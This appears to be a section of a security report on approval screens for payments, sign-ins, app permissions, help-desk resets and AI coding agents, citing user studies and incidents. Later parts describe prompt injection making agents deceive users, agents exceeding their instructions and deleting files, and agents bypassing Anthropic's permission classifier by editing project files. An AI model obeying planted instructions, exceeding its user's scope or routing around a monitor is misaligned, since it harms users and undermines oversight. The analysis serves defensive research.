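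Qin and Duan tested a decoded screen on 128 experienced wallet users. Half saw a copy of an ordinary software wallet, and the others saw the same requests with a plain-language summary, highlighted fields and a color-coded risk rating. Each person decided whether to sign six simulated requests. The table gives the share who signed:

| Request | Risk | Ordinary screen | Decoded screen |
|---|---|---|---|
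| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organization | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending of a token | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

With the decoded screen, people signed low-risk requests more often and high-risk ones less often. The largest drop was for unlimited spending, a standing permission for a contract to take any amount of a token, now or later. But more than one in six people still signed the phishing request, and fewer went ahead with the token swap.

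It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from decoding, because the experimental screen also rated each request as low, medium or high risk, and participants mentioned those ratings more than anything else. A real wallet that labels the fields correctly but gives no rating may do less well, and a real rating will sometimes be wrong. Participants also had no money at risk in the study.

Qin and Duan state that each group had 64 people, but the percentages in the table only fit groups of 52 and 51. For example, 9.8 percent is 5 people out of 51, and no whole number out of 64 gives that figure. Some participants seem to be missing from the results without explanation. The differences for the high-risk requests are large enough to take seriously, but another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on their exact size.

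### Addresses that differ only in the middle

None of the six requests tested whether people would notice a wrong address that looked right. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after the opening "0x", and screens often shorten it. Castillo and colleagues leave shortening to the device, and their example, 0x5aAe...eAed, shows only eight of the 40 characters. They also recommend that wallets display full addresses alongside names "in some form".

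Each character has 16 possible values, so a random address would match those eight about once in 4.3 billion tries (16⁸). This makes an accidental match very unlikely but gives little protection against an attacker, who can keep generating addresses until one matches.

In address poisoning, an attacker uses an address that resembles one the victim has paid before to place a small or empty transaction in the victim's history. The victim later copies the attacker's address from there, mistaking it for the familiar one. *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (2025) identified 270 million attempts against 17 million victims over two years on two blockchains. At least 6,633 succeeded, with losses of at least $83.8 million.

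That is about one success in 40,000 attempts. *Address Poisoning*, by Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks, puts the rate since January 2025 at about one in 200. The two counts cover different periods and probably define success differently, so the 200-fold difference isn't evidence of a matching rise in carelessness. Even the lower rate can be profitable because each attempt costs so little.

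A device that correctly shows the attacker's address gives limited protection, because the person compares only its first and last characters with the ones they remember. *EthClipper* (2021) reports a small study by Almutairi and Al-Megren in which people used a hardware wallet to check Bitcoin addresses that the researchers had altered. People approved an altered address more often when it shared more characters with the real one.

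Comparing all 40 characters would catch the difference only if the person had the right address to compare with. Someone who copied the attacker's address from their history and checked the device against that history would find a match. The address needs to come from a source the attacker can't write to, such as a list the company confirmed with each recipient in advance. This is the same precaution as calling a supplier on a number from the signed contract.

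Software is also much better than people at comparing strings. A wallet can check a new address against the company's confirmed list and show "Bybit hot wallet, confirmed 3 March" when all 40 characters match. If only the beginning and end match, it can refuse to sign and show the two addresses one above the other, with the differing characters marked.

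## Fields needed to approve sign-ins, app permissions and administrator access

A mistaken payment loses the amount on the screen, but the damage from a mistaken access approval isn't fixed, because whoever gets in can read mail, download customer records or use one account to reach others. The approver may be an employee with a phone, an administrator or a help-desk worker, and in each case the attacker has to make a stranger's request look like a colleague's.

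### Sign-in prompts on a phone

Many companies require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity in addition to the password. In a common version, the employee types a password on a laptop, and an app on their phone shows a notification with two buttons, Approve and Deny. The original screens did not show which login had triggered the notification, so employees saw the same two buttons whether they were signing in themselves or a stranger had just entered their stolen password.

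Uber lost control of an account this way in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, until the contractor accepted one. Dark Reading adds that the attacker also posed as tech support on WhatsApp and told the contractor to accept. Uber's statement doesn't mention this message. If it was sent, the contractor had a plausible reason to approve and nothing on the screen to check it against.

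In MFA fatigue attacks, also called push bombing, attackers send hundreds of prompts in a short time, according to *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Some people press Approve by accident or to stop the prompts, while others assume that one of the requests must be genuine. Microsoft saw about 6,000 such attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023 (IT Brew, 2024).

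Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, examined 15,000 fatigue attacks from June 2023 to May 2024. Users accepted 5 percent. The name "fatigue" is slightly misleading, because most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. In the US, the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people are logging in and expect a prompt. A single request sent when the user expects one probably works better than 50 sent at midnight.

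Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, writes that about 1 percent of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. That sounds low, but an attacker needs only one person. If each of N employees accepts with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each employee has a 1 percent chance of approving an attacker's prompt, an attacker who holds 100 employees' passwords and sends each of them one prompt has a 63 percent chance of getting in. With 300 passwords, the chance is 95 percent.

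### Number matching

The main remedy ties each approval to one login by displaying a number on the login page that the employee has to type into the phone. If an attacker is logging in somewhere else, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the employee can't see it. Sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker, because every login has its own number.

Typing the code is essential. Under an older method, the phone and the login page both displayed a code, and the employee confirmed that they matched. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the 2025 guideline SP 800-63B-4, no longer accepts this method because people press Approve without comparing the codes. It also rejects screens that list a few codes to choose from. If the phone shows three numbers, someone who picks one at random to dismiss the prompt will be right a third of the time.

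NIST also requires the code to have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes, and it recommends limiting how many notifications a system sends. Microsoft's number had two digits when Weinert described it, so a product advertised as having "number matching" may not meet NIST's requirements.

Microsoft's app can show two more fields, which administrators switch on separately. Microsoft's *Use additional context in Authenticator notifications* describes them as the application's name and a location derived from the login's IP address. The system fills in both fields, but an attacker can influence them by signing in to an ordinary application, such as email, and by connecting through a service that makes the login appear to come from the employee's city. A familiar location is therefore weak evidence that a request is genuine, though a strange one is still a good reason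 to refuse it.

According to Weinert, number matching and the extra fields together "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies with live customers. Weinert worked for Microsoft, which sells the product, and doesn't say how many customers were studied or for how long. The studies also tested both changes together, so we can't tell from them how much the name and location add. I still find a large effect believable, because number matching makes an accidental approval nearly impossible. Microsoft enforced number matching for all users of its app's push notifications from 8 May 2023, Dark Reading reported.

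Microsoft lists older server components that still show plain Approve and Deny buttons. Two of them, Active Directory Federation Services and Network Policy Server, don't support the application name or location either, so some of their users get a prompt with none of the new protections. People who sign in to certain Microsoft apps on the phone that holds the authenticator also answer Yes or No without entering a number. Microsoft considers this safe because the prompt appears only on the device that started the login.

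A denied prompt often means that someone has stolen the employee's password, because the system sends a prompt only after the correct password is entered. CISA advises companies to investigate every denial. A third button, "This wasn't me", could start that investigation without relying on the employee to write to the security team.

### When a caller supplies the number

Number matching fails if the attacker can talk to the employee. Okta, which sells sign-in software, describes the attack in *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026). The employee gets a call that appears to come from the company's support line and visits a web page that looks like the company's own. The caller changes the page to match the conversation. When the real prompt arrives on the phone, the employee has already seen a message on the page saying to expect it, and the caller reads out the number to enter.

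The attacker controls the caller and the page and has passed on the number, so all three agree with the prompt the employee sees. The number shows only that the employee is in contact with whoever can see the login page.

Published advice conflicts on whether number matching is phishing-resistant, meaning that a fake website cannot capture the sign-in and pass it on. Google Cloud says it is, but NIST says that sign-ins approved through a separate channel are not. Okta agrees with NIST, and the calls it describes show that NIST is right. By January 2026, Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's own incident-response business, advised companies to remove push notifications altogether and use passkeys or security keys.

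A passkey works better because it does not rely on the employee to recognize a fake site. The browser checks the website's address, and the passkey works only on the site that registered it. An employee on a fake page cannot hand over the sign-in, even if a caller has convinced them to try.

Attackers have responded by targeting registration. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* judges it likely that one group tricks users into approving a passkey that the attacker is setting up. The attacker then signs in with a valid passkey. A registration screen therefore needs stronger wording than a login screen, such as "This adds a new device that can sign in as you from now on", and should show the device type and where the request started. The system should also notify every device the employee registered earlier.

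### App permissions and the false "Google Docs"

When someone connects an outside app to an account, the account's provider, such as Google or Microsoft, shows a different screen with the app's name and the permissions it requests. If the person presses Allow, the provider gives the app a token, a string of characters that works like a key. The app never receives the password, which is the purpose of OAuth, the standard behind these screens.

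The token is a standing grant, an approval that also covers later, similar actions. An app with permission to read mail can read new mail without another approval, and changing the password may not stop it. Mandiant advises companies under attack to revoke these authorizations as well as end active sessions.

On 3 May 2017, many Gmail users received an email inviting them to open a shared document, often from someone they knew. The link led to Google's real permission page, where an app that its developer had named "Google Docs" asked for access to their mail and contacts. Those who agreed gave the app the means to send the same invitation to people in their address books. The fields on the page sort like this:

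| Field | What people saw | Source | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| App name | "Google Docs" | Requester-supplied | "An outside app that calls itself Google Docs" |
| Developer | A contact address, hidden until the person clicked the name | Requester-supplied | "Google did not make this app", in plain view |
| Permissions | Read, send, delete and manage email; manage contacts | System-derived | A note that opening a document requires neither |
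| Address of the page | Google's own | System-derived | Nothing, because the page was genuine |

The permission list was accurate and fairly readable, yet people agreed to it. With Google's name at the top, full access to Gmail probably seemed unremarkable, since Google already stores the mail. The same list would have looked alarming under any other name. Google said it stopped the attack within about an hour and that fewer than 0.1 percent of Gmail users were affected. Gmail had more than a billion accounts, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

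Google later tightened its checks on misleading names and began warning users about unverified apps. Microsoft puts a blue badge beside the name of a publisher that has proved its identity through Microsoft's partner program. Publisher verification makes the developer's name an independently verified field. It establishes which company registered the app, but not whether the app is safe or needs the permissions it requests.

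Publisher verification can also fail. Microsoft disclosed in January 2023 that attackers had posed as real companies to join its partner program, then put the verified badge on malicious apps. On those apps, the badge was worse than no badge because it marked a false publisher name as verified by Microsoft.

A readable permission list needs to describe what each permission lets the app do. Microsoft's screen explains one common permission as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". An approver could easily take that for a technicality, but the permission lets the app keep working when the person is not using it. For an app with mail access, "Can read your mail at any time, until you remove it" would be clearer. The list should also put the permissions that can do the most damage at the top, because on a phone a request to send mail can be hidden below the visible part of the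 screen by a harmless request to view the person's name.

### Phone calls about Salesforce

In June 2025, Google's threat researchers exposed a group they track as UNC6040. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group used phone calls to get into companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service where businesses keep customer records, to steal data and extort money.

According to Google, the callers posed as IT support and led employees to a Salesforce page for connecting apps, where they approved an altered version of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool that exports records in bulk. The attackers could choose the app's name, and in some cases it appeared as "My Ticket Portal", which fitted their story about a support ticket. Google later said the group had also reached one of Google's own Salesforce systems.

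The requester supplied the app's name, as in 2017, but this time a caller could explain away anything odd. The screen lacked a field stating the effect of approval, such as "This app can copy every customer record you can see". Even that might not have stopped an employee who believed the caller. A better screen would not have offered customer service staff the choice at all.

Companies can require administrator consent, which lets ordinary employees connect only apps that an administrator has already allowed. Mandiant recommends it for new app registrations in Microsoft's directory. Salesforce introduced a similar restriction in September 2025, when it began blocking most users from connecting apps their company had not installed.

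Administrator consent leaves attackers with fewer people worth calling, but they can still call those who approve apps. Mandiant reports that attackers have posed as outside vendors and persuaded help-desk staff to approve or install malicious apps. In Microsoft's version, an employee can request an app that policy blocks and type a justification for the administrator. An attacker on the phone could dictate that justification, which the administrator would then read under a trusted colleague's name.

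The administrator's screen therefore needs facts that the employee cannot write. Mandiant tells companies to log each app's name and identifier, the user, the permissions and the origin of the request, so they can spot suspicious apps afterwards. Most of that would be just as useful before the approval. I would add the date the developer registered the app and the number of colleagues who already use it. If an app was registered in the past week, has no users and requests access to every customer record, the administrator should phone the employee before approving it.

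### Temporary administrator roles

After the contractor at Uber accepted the prompt, the attacker got into several other employees' accounts, which gave them elevated permissions in tools including Google's office suite and Slack. Uber does not mention any further approval step before the attacker gained those permissions. When people hold administrator rights permanently, anyone who takes over their accounts gets those rights too.

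With privileged-access tools, employees who are eligible for a powerful role do not hold it until they request it, and their access expires after a few hours. Mandiant recommends this for roles such as Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft's directory, with an approval and a justification required for each request.

The role, scope and duration in Microsoft's sample record are accurate but hard to interpret. "Global Administrator" sounds like a job title, and an approver may not know that the holder can reset the chief executive's password. A scope of "/" is even less clear. The screen should list the three or four most dangerous things the role allows, in wording that the company's security team has checked.

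A role that expires at 18:00 can have lasting effects, because its holder has five and a half hours to create a second account or connect an app. Showing only "Until 18:00" is therefore misleading about the risk, and the screen should also show that some changes will remain after the role ends.

Microsoft's documentation describes the ticket number as an information-only field that the tool does not compare with any ticketing system, so a requester can type any number. The number still looks like evidence that somebody has planned the work, and an approver with a queue of requests is unlikely to open another program to check it.

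To make the ticket useful, the software should retrieve it and check:

1. that the ticket exists and is still open;
2. that it assigns the work to the requester;
3. that it names the system the role would cover;
4. that the planned time includes the present;
5. that someone other than the requester created or approved it.

The fifth check matters most because, without it, an attacker who controls an employee's account can open a ticket, copy its number into the request and pass the other four. Even when a request passes all five, the approver knows only that the work is real. The person asking may still be an impostor who found the ticket by reading the employee's mail.

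Multi-party approval requires more than one person to agree. Google offers it for sensitive settings in its office suite, where a second top-level administrator must confirm the change. Mandiant recommends at least two approvals before anyone changes important program code. Designers should check how many approvals a product requires, not just how many people receive the request. In Microsoft's privileged-access tool, one approver's answer decides the request even when five people receive it.

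Requiring two approvers stops an attacker with one stolen administrator account from granting it more power. It is less effective against a convincing false explanation, which can deceive both approvers, so they should have separate tasks, as for payments. One approver, from the team that owns the system, judges whether the work needs the requested role. The other calls the requester on a number from the company directory and confirms that they asked for it.

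Requiring a second approver can delay repairs when a system fails at night and the approver is asleep. Companies usually keep an emergency account for this. The account should work without approval but always trigger an alarm, and somebody should review each use the next day.

Software can also refuse some requests before anyone sees them. Mandiant suggests rules that allow certain roles only during working hours, or only for resources whose names start with a set prefix. These rules apply no matter how persuasive the requester is. They also leave approvers with fewer requests to judge, so approvers should be able to give each one more attention.

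### Help-desk resets

An employee who has lost a phone cannot use it to approve requests, so companies let the help desk reset passwords and register new devices. The help-desk worker is then the approver and relies on the caller's story in place of an approval screen. The worker may see a complete employee record, but nothing in it shows that the caller is that employee.

In July 2025, the US cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT company that ran its help desk. The complaint alleges that in August 2023 a caller asked for access to an employee's account, and Cognizant's staff reset the password and MFA without checking who was calling. Clorox claims about $380 million in damages and quotes from what it presents as recordings of the calls. Cognizant disputes the claim, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox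 was responsible for its own security.

A complaint gives one side's account, not a court's findings. The recordings, if accurate and complete, would be strong evidence of what the staff asked, but they would not show who had to design the procedure or how much of the damage a proper check would have prevented.

Less is public about the April 2025 attack on Marks and Spencer, the British retailer. In July 2025, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation", using a real person's details, and that a third party was involved. Press reports said the attackers deceived a help desk. Norman's testimony is the company's own account and doesn't include what the deceived person saw or asked.

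Two organizations with no stake in either dispute provide better evidence that the problem is common. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security states in an alert that in several recent incidents attackers convinced support staff to reset MFA or register the attackers' devices. Cisco Talos reports that attacks in which criminals register their own device or take over an existing one rose by 178 percent in 2025, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering devices. Cisco sells protection against these attacks and does not give the counts behind the percentage.

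The usual security questions, such as date of birth or employee number, don't help much because strangers may know the answers. Mandiant warns that the criminals behind the 2026 calls already have employee numbers, US social security numbers and managers' names from earlier thefts.

Mandiant recommends the following instead:

- Never reset a password during an incoming call. Hang up and ring the employee on a number already on file.
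- While the risk is high, hold a live video call in which the employee shows a government ID next to their face, and compare the name with the company's record.
- Get approval from the employee's known manager through a separate channel.
- If video is impossible, use another strong check, such as asking the employee to come in.
- If the caller claims to work for a vendor, end the call and contact the vendor's account manager using details on file.

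Calling the employee back on the number on file gives the most protection for the least effort, because an attacker can fake the number shown on an incoming call much more easily than answer the employee's phone. It fails if the attacker has changed the number on file or taken over the employee's phone line. NIST tells sign-in systems to check for a recent SIM change or a move to another carrier before relying on a phone, and a help desk can do the same. If the number on file changed recently, the help desk worker should call an older one.

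Video checks are weaker than they seem, because deepfakes can fool staff, as they fooled an Arup employee on a video call, and an ID card is hard to inspect through a webcam. A caller can also deceive the manager, so the help desk must be the one to contact the manager. Using all three checks at least forces an attacker to defeat each one separately.

Help-desk workers also need protection from pressure. A caller who claims to be a locked-out executive can make the checks feel insulting, and a worker rewarded for short calls has little reason to insist. As with payments to new accounts, the reset button should stay disabled until the worker has logged the call-back, so the worker can truthfully tell an angry caller that the system doesn't allow a reset without it.

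### Minimum fields for an access approval

The same seven fields cover most access requests. In the example below, M. Okafor, a fictional database engineer, appears to ask for the Global Administrator role at 13:10 on a weekday. The request includes a ticket number, which the software has looked up.

| Field | What the screen shows | Source | What the approver should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | M. Okafor, database team | System-derived, from the login | Decide whether this person's job ever needs the role |
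| How the system verified them | Passkey, registered 40 minutes ago after a help-desk reset | System-derived, from the sign-in records | Treat the identity as unproven and call the directory number |
| What the permission allows | Reset any password, create administrators, switch off MFA | System-derived, with wording checked by the security team | Ask whether a smaller role would do |
| On what | The whole company directory, 4,200 accounts | System-derived, from the grant | Limit it to the system that needs work |
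| Until when | 18:00 today; any accounts created will remain | System-derived, from the grant and the role | Shorten it, and review the changes afterwards |
| What is unusual | First request for this role; ticket 5521 is open but concerns a printer | System-derived, from past requests and the ticket system | Refuse unless Okafor and the ticket's owner can both explain it |
| Requester's reason, unverified | "Routine maintenance" | Requester-supplied | Give it no weight as evidence |

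Most screens lack the second row. Okafor's name is correct, the passkey is valid and the ticket exists, but all of this would still be true if someone had talked the help desk into a reset at 12:30. A screen that shows only the role and the reason omits the earlier approval that this one depends on.

Other access requests need the same fields in a different form. A sign-in prompt on a phone has room for perhaps three: the application, the location and anything unusual. The user also types a number that ties these details to one login. On an app-permission screen, "who" means the verified publisher, and "until when" is usually "until you remove it". When an AI agent requests a role, the screen must also show whom the agent is acting for.

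The row for unusual facts should show warnings sparingly, for the same reason that payment screens should limit name-check warnings. A company should count how often each warning appears on requests that turn out to be genuine and remove the ones that appear constantly.

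## What approvers notice and how often to ask them

An approval screen can contain all the right fields and still fail if the approver doesn't read them. Researchers test this by mixing harmful requests with ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones people refuse. In recent studies, people refused between one in seven and three in four harmful requests, depending on the screen and the task.

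This weakness is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2010 to 2013 which found that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate, and that few phone users read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. Psychologists call this habituation, meaning that people respond less and less to a repeated signal. The hardware wallet users who approved altered Bitcoin addresses showed that repetition isn't the only cause.

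### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

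Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which looks like approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early in a session.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change that replaced most permission prompts with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. Anthropic also doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the choice wasn't random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. A payments team would probably do better than 13.6 percent, but the result is still too poor for anyone to rely on a bare prompt to stop a dangerous action.

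### When the agent deceives its user

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an attacker has compromised their agent. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine scenarios, using agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate, answering email and planning a trip. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé changed how the agent ranked the candidates. In another, the agent inflated the price of one travel option to favor a competitor.

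Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. Of those who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6 percent noticed something. A small reminder beside every answer raised this to 20.0 percent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0 percent. Very few participants understood what had happened, and only 2.7 percent of those who saw the notice at the start could correctly describe the attack.

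The interrupting alert helped most when the answer was easy to check. In the web search task, it raised the share of participants who noticed from 9.8 to 50 percent. In the trip-planning task, which required comparing prices and routes, the share rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent. One participant "only checked the first few things if they matched" and then trusted the agent. An alert should therefore show something the person can check in a few seconds, such as the old and new account numbers side by side.

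Warnings can also backfire. Some participants who missed the attack said the alerts had made them feel safer, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

These results probably overstate the alert's benefit, because it appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and a real product would have to detect that output first. The group sizes are unclear. Li and colleagues give them as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, and their overall figure of 14.1 percent fits only the second set. With groups of 60, the difference between the reminder and the alert is too small to rely on.

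### What a better screen adds

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, each adding information or better organization to the one before. The 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, 960 in total, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
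| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the file report.csv, the last version quoted the user's restriction, highlighted the relevant earlier steps and stated above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It contained no new facts, and the volunteer had to decide whether the attachment broke the restriction.

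The improvement from 55.0 to 32.5 percent is fairly solid, but the last step, from 32.5 to 24.2 percent, could be chance. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the organized screen. If every decision had been independent, the margin of error on that difference would be

1.96 × √(0.325 × 0.675 / 120 + 0.242 × 0.758 / 120) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points either way, and the observed difference is only 8.3. The decisions weren't independent either, because each screen had just 20 users and one careless person could approve several harmful requests. After allowing for this, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. They also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. For requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two screens did equally badly,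 with 7 of 30 approved on each.

Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers refused 45 percent of harmful requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The volunteers had nothing to do but judge requests, saw only 12, and soon had reason to expect harmful ones. The testers were trying to do other work. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but an approver who interrupts other work to answer a prompt is much more like the testers than the volunteers.

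The fullest screen took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the plainest one. At 100 requests a day, that adds 28 minutes, and few people will keep reading that carefully. This screen is practical for a handful of important requests.

### Approving a plan or every step

Anthropic reports that in everyday use of Claude Code, people approve 97 percent of prompts for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. These figures suggest that people read plans, though many who reject one probably just want the work done differently. A plan arrives before the work starts, describes it in ordinary language and concerns choices the user has an opinion about. The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless with single actions, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

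In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices reported approving without close review more often than the others. They may simply use agents more, but the finding gives little reason to expect that awareness training alone will help.

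Approving only the plan is risky because the agent writes the plan before it has read the material for the task. In the invoice example, the planted instructions were in a vendor's note that the agent opened later. A plan to "reconcile the invoices and send the auditor the totals" would have been accurate when the user approved it. Plan approval is a form of standing grant that an attack partway through the task can exploit.

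It works better to approve the plan once and then pause for confirmation before any step that can't be undone. People seem to like such checkpoints. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming everything at the end. That preference doesn't show that checkpoints protect people, because people also say they prefer tools that protect them poorly.

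### Why fewer prompts may not be enough

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people were no more careful when asked less often, although they should be if repetition makes people careless. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

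People in one group approved or denied each of the 18 actions and blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. For a second group, a language model approved eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for people to decide. That group blocked 53.9 percent of the excessive actions. Cutting the number of prompts by almost half brought no visible improvement, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

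The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40 percent of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

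The study had one author, and participants had no real money at stake. Yan also recruited extra people only for the third group, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random. Some of the "excessive" actions were welcome. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which doesn't suggest they weren't paying attention.

Users often write standing rules to avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

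Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may be approving only out of tiredness. "Don't ask again" is therefore a poor option to show someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that day. Software can instead put the option on a settings page, limit it to one narrow action and make it expire.

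### The case for an automated reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. The classifier checks most other actions, including commands and web requests. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

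The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also found that the classifier performed worse when given both the explanations and the results of earlier actions.

In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did as well late in a session as early on. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

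Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

The practical argument for a classifier is that many people have already stopped reviewing approval prompts. For someone who has switched off every prompt, one that misses one dangerous action in ten is a large improvement. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the classifier was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

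### The case against

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated the classifier on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not.

| Test material | Tested by | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
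| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Anthropic | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions the classifier checked | Ji and colleagues | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% |

The last figure is higher because more than a third of the actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file inside the project, which the system allows without a check. The false alarm rate varied just as much. Anthropic measured 0.4 percent on its employees' ordinary work, and Ji and colleagues measured 31.9 percent on their tasks.

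Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks are so different. They also tested a version of the classifier from before August 2026, when Anthropic reported improvements. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the classifier with invented cases. The classifier missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward.

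In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with the classifier on. But fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier works.

A person should have an advantage over a classifier when a request is ambiguous, because the user knows what they meant. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. The hired testers lacked the user's advantage because the project wasn't theirs, so their failure doesn't show that an owner would add nothing. Nobody has yet compared owners with a classifier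 on ambiguous requests from the owners' own work.

An attacker who finds a gap in a shared classifier can also use that gap against every customer, whereas human approvers make different mistakes from one another. And software makers aren't free to remove some approvals, such as those for payments covered by Article 5.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and some of its customers do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who use the classifier for routine work but ban the most dangerous commands. One engineer switches back to manual approval before the agent sends code reviews in his name.

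### Which actions to stop for

A prompt is worth showing when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the approver's time:

q × s × L > c

where q is the chance that the action is harmful, s the share of harmful requests the approver stops, L the loss, and c the cost of asking. Suppose that one action in 10,000 would cause a €50,000 loss. An approver who stops 17 percent of harmful requests saves €0.85 per prompt on average. At €60 an hour, a 16-second prompt costs about €0.27, so it is worth showing. If fatigue lowers s to 5 percent, the saving falls to €0.25 and the prompt no longer pays for itself. The harm rate and the loss are invented, but they show how unnecessary prompts can make the necessary ones worthless.

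The loss L is small when someone can easily undo the action, so reversibility is the best way to sort requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or had a weakness that could lead to misuse. User review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do; some reports had both causes. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the victims couldn't fully recover what they had lost. People report only some incidents, so the study can't show how often agents cause harm.

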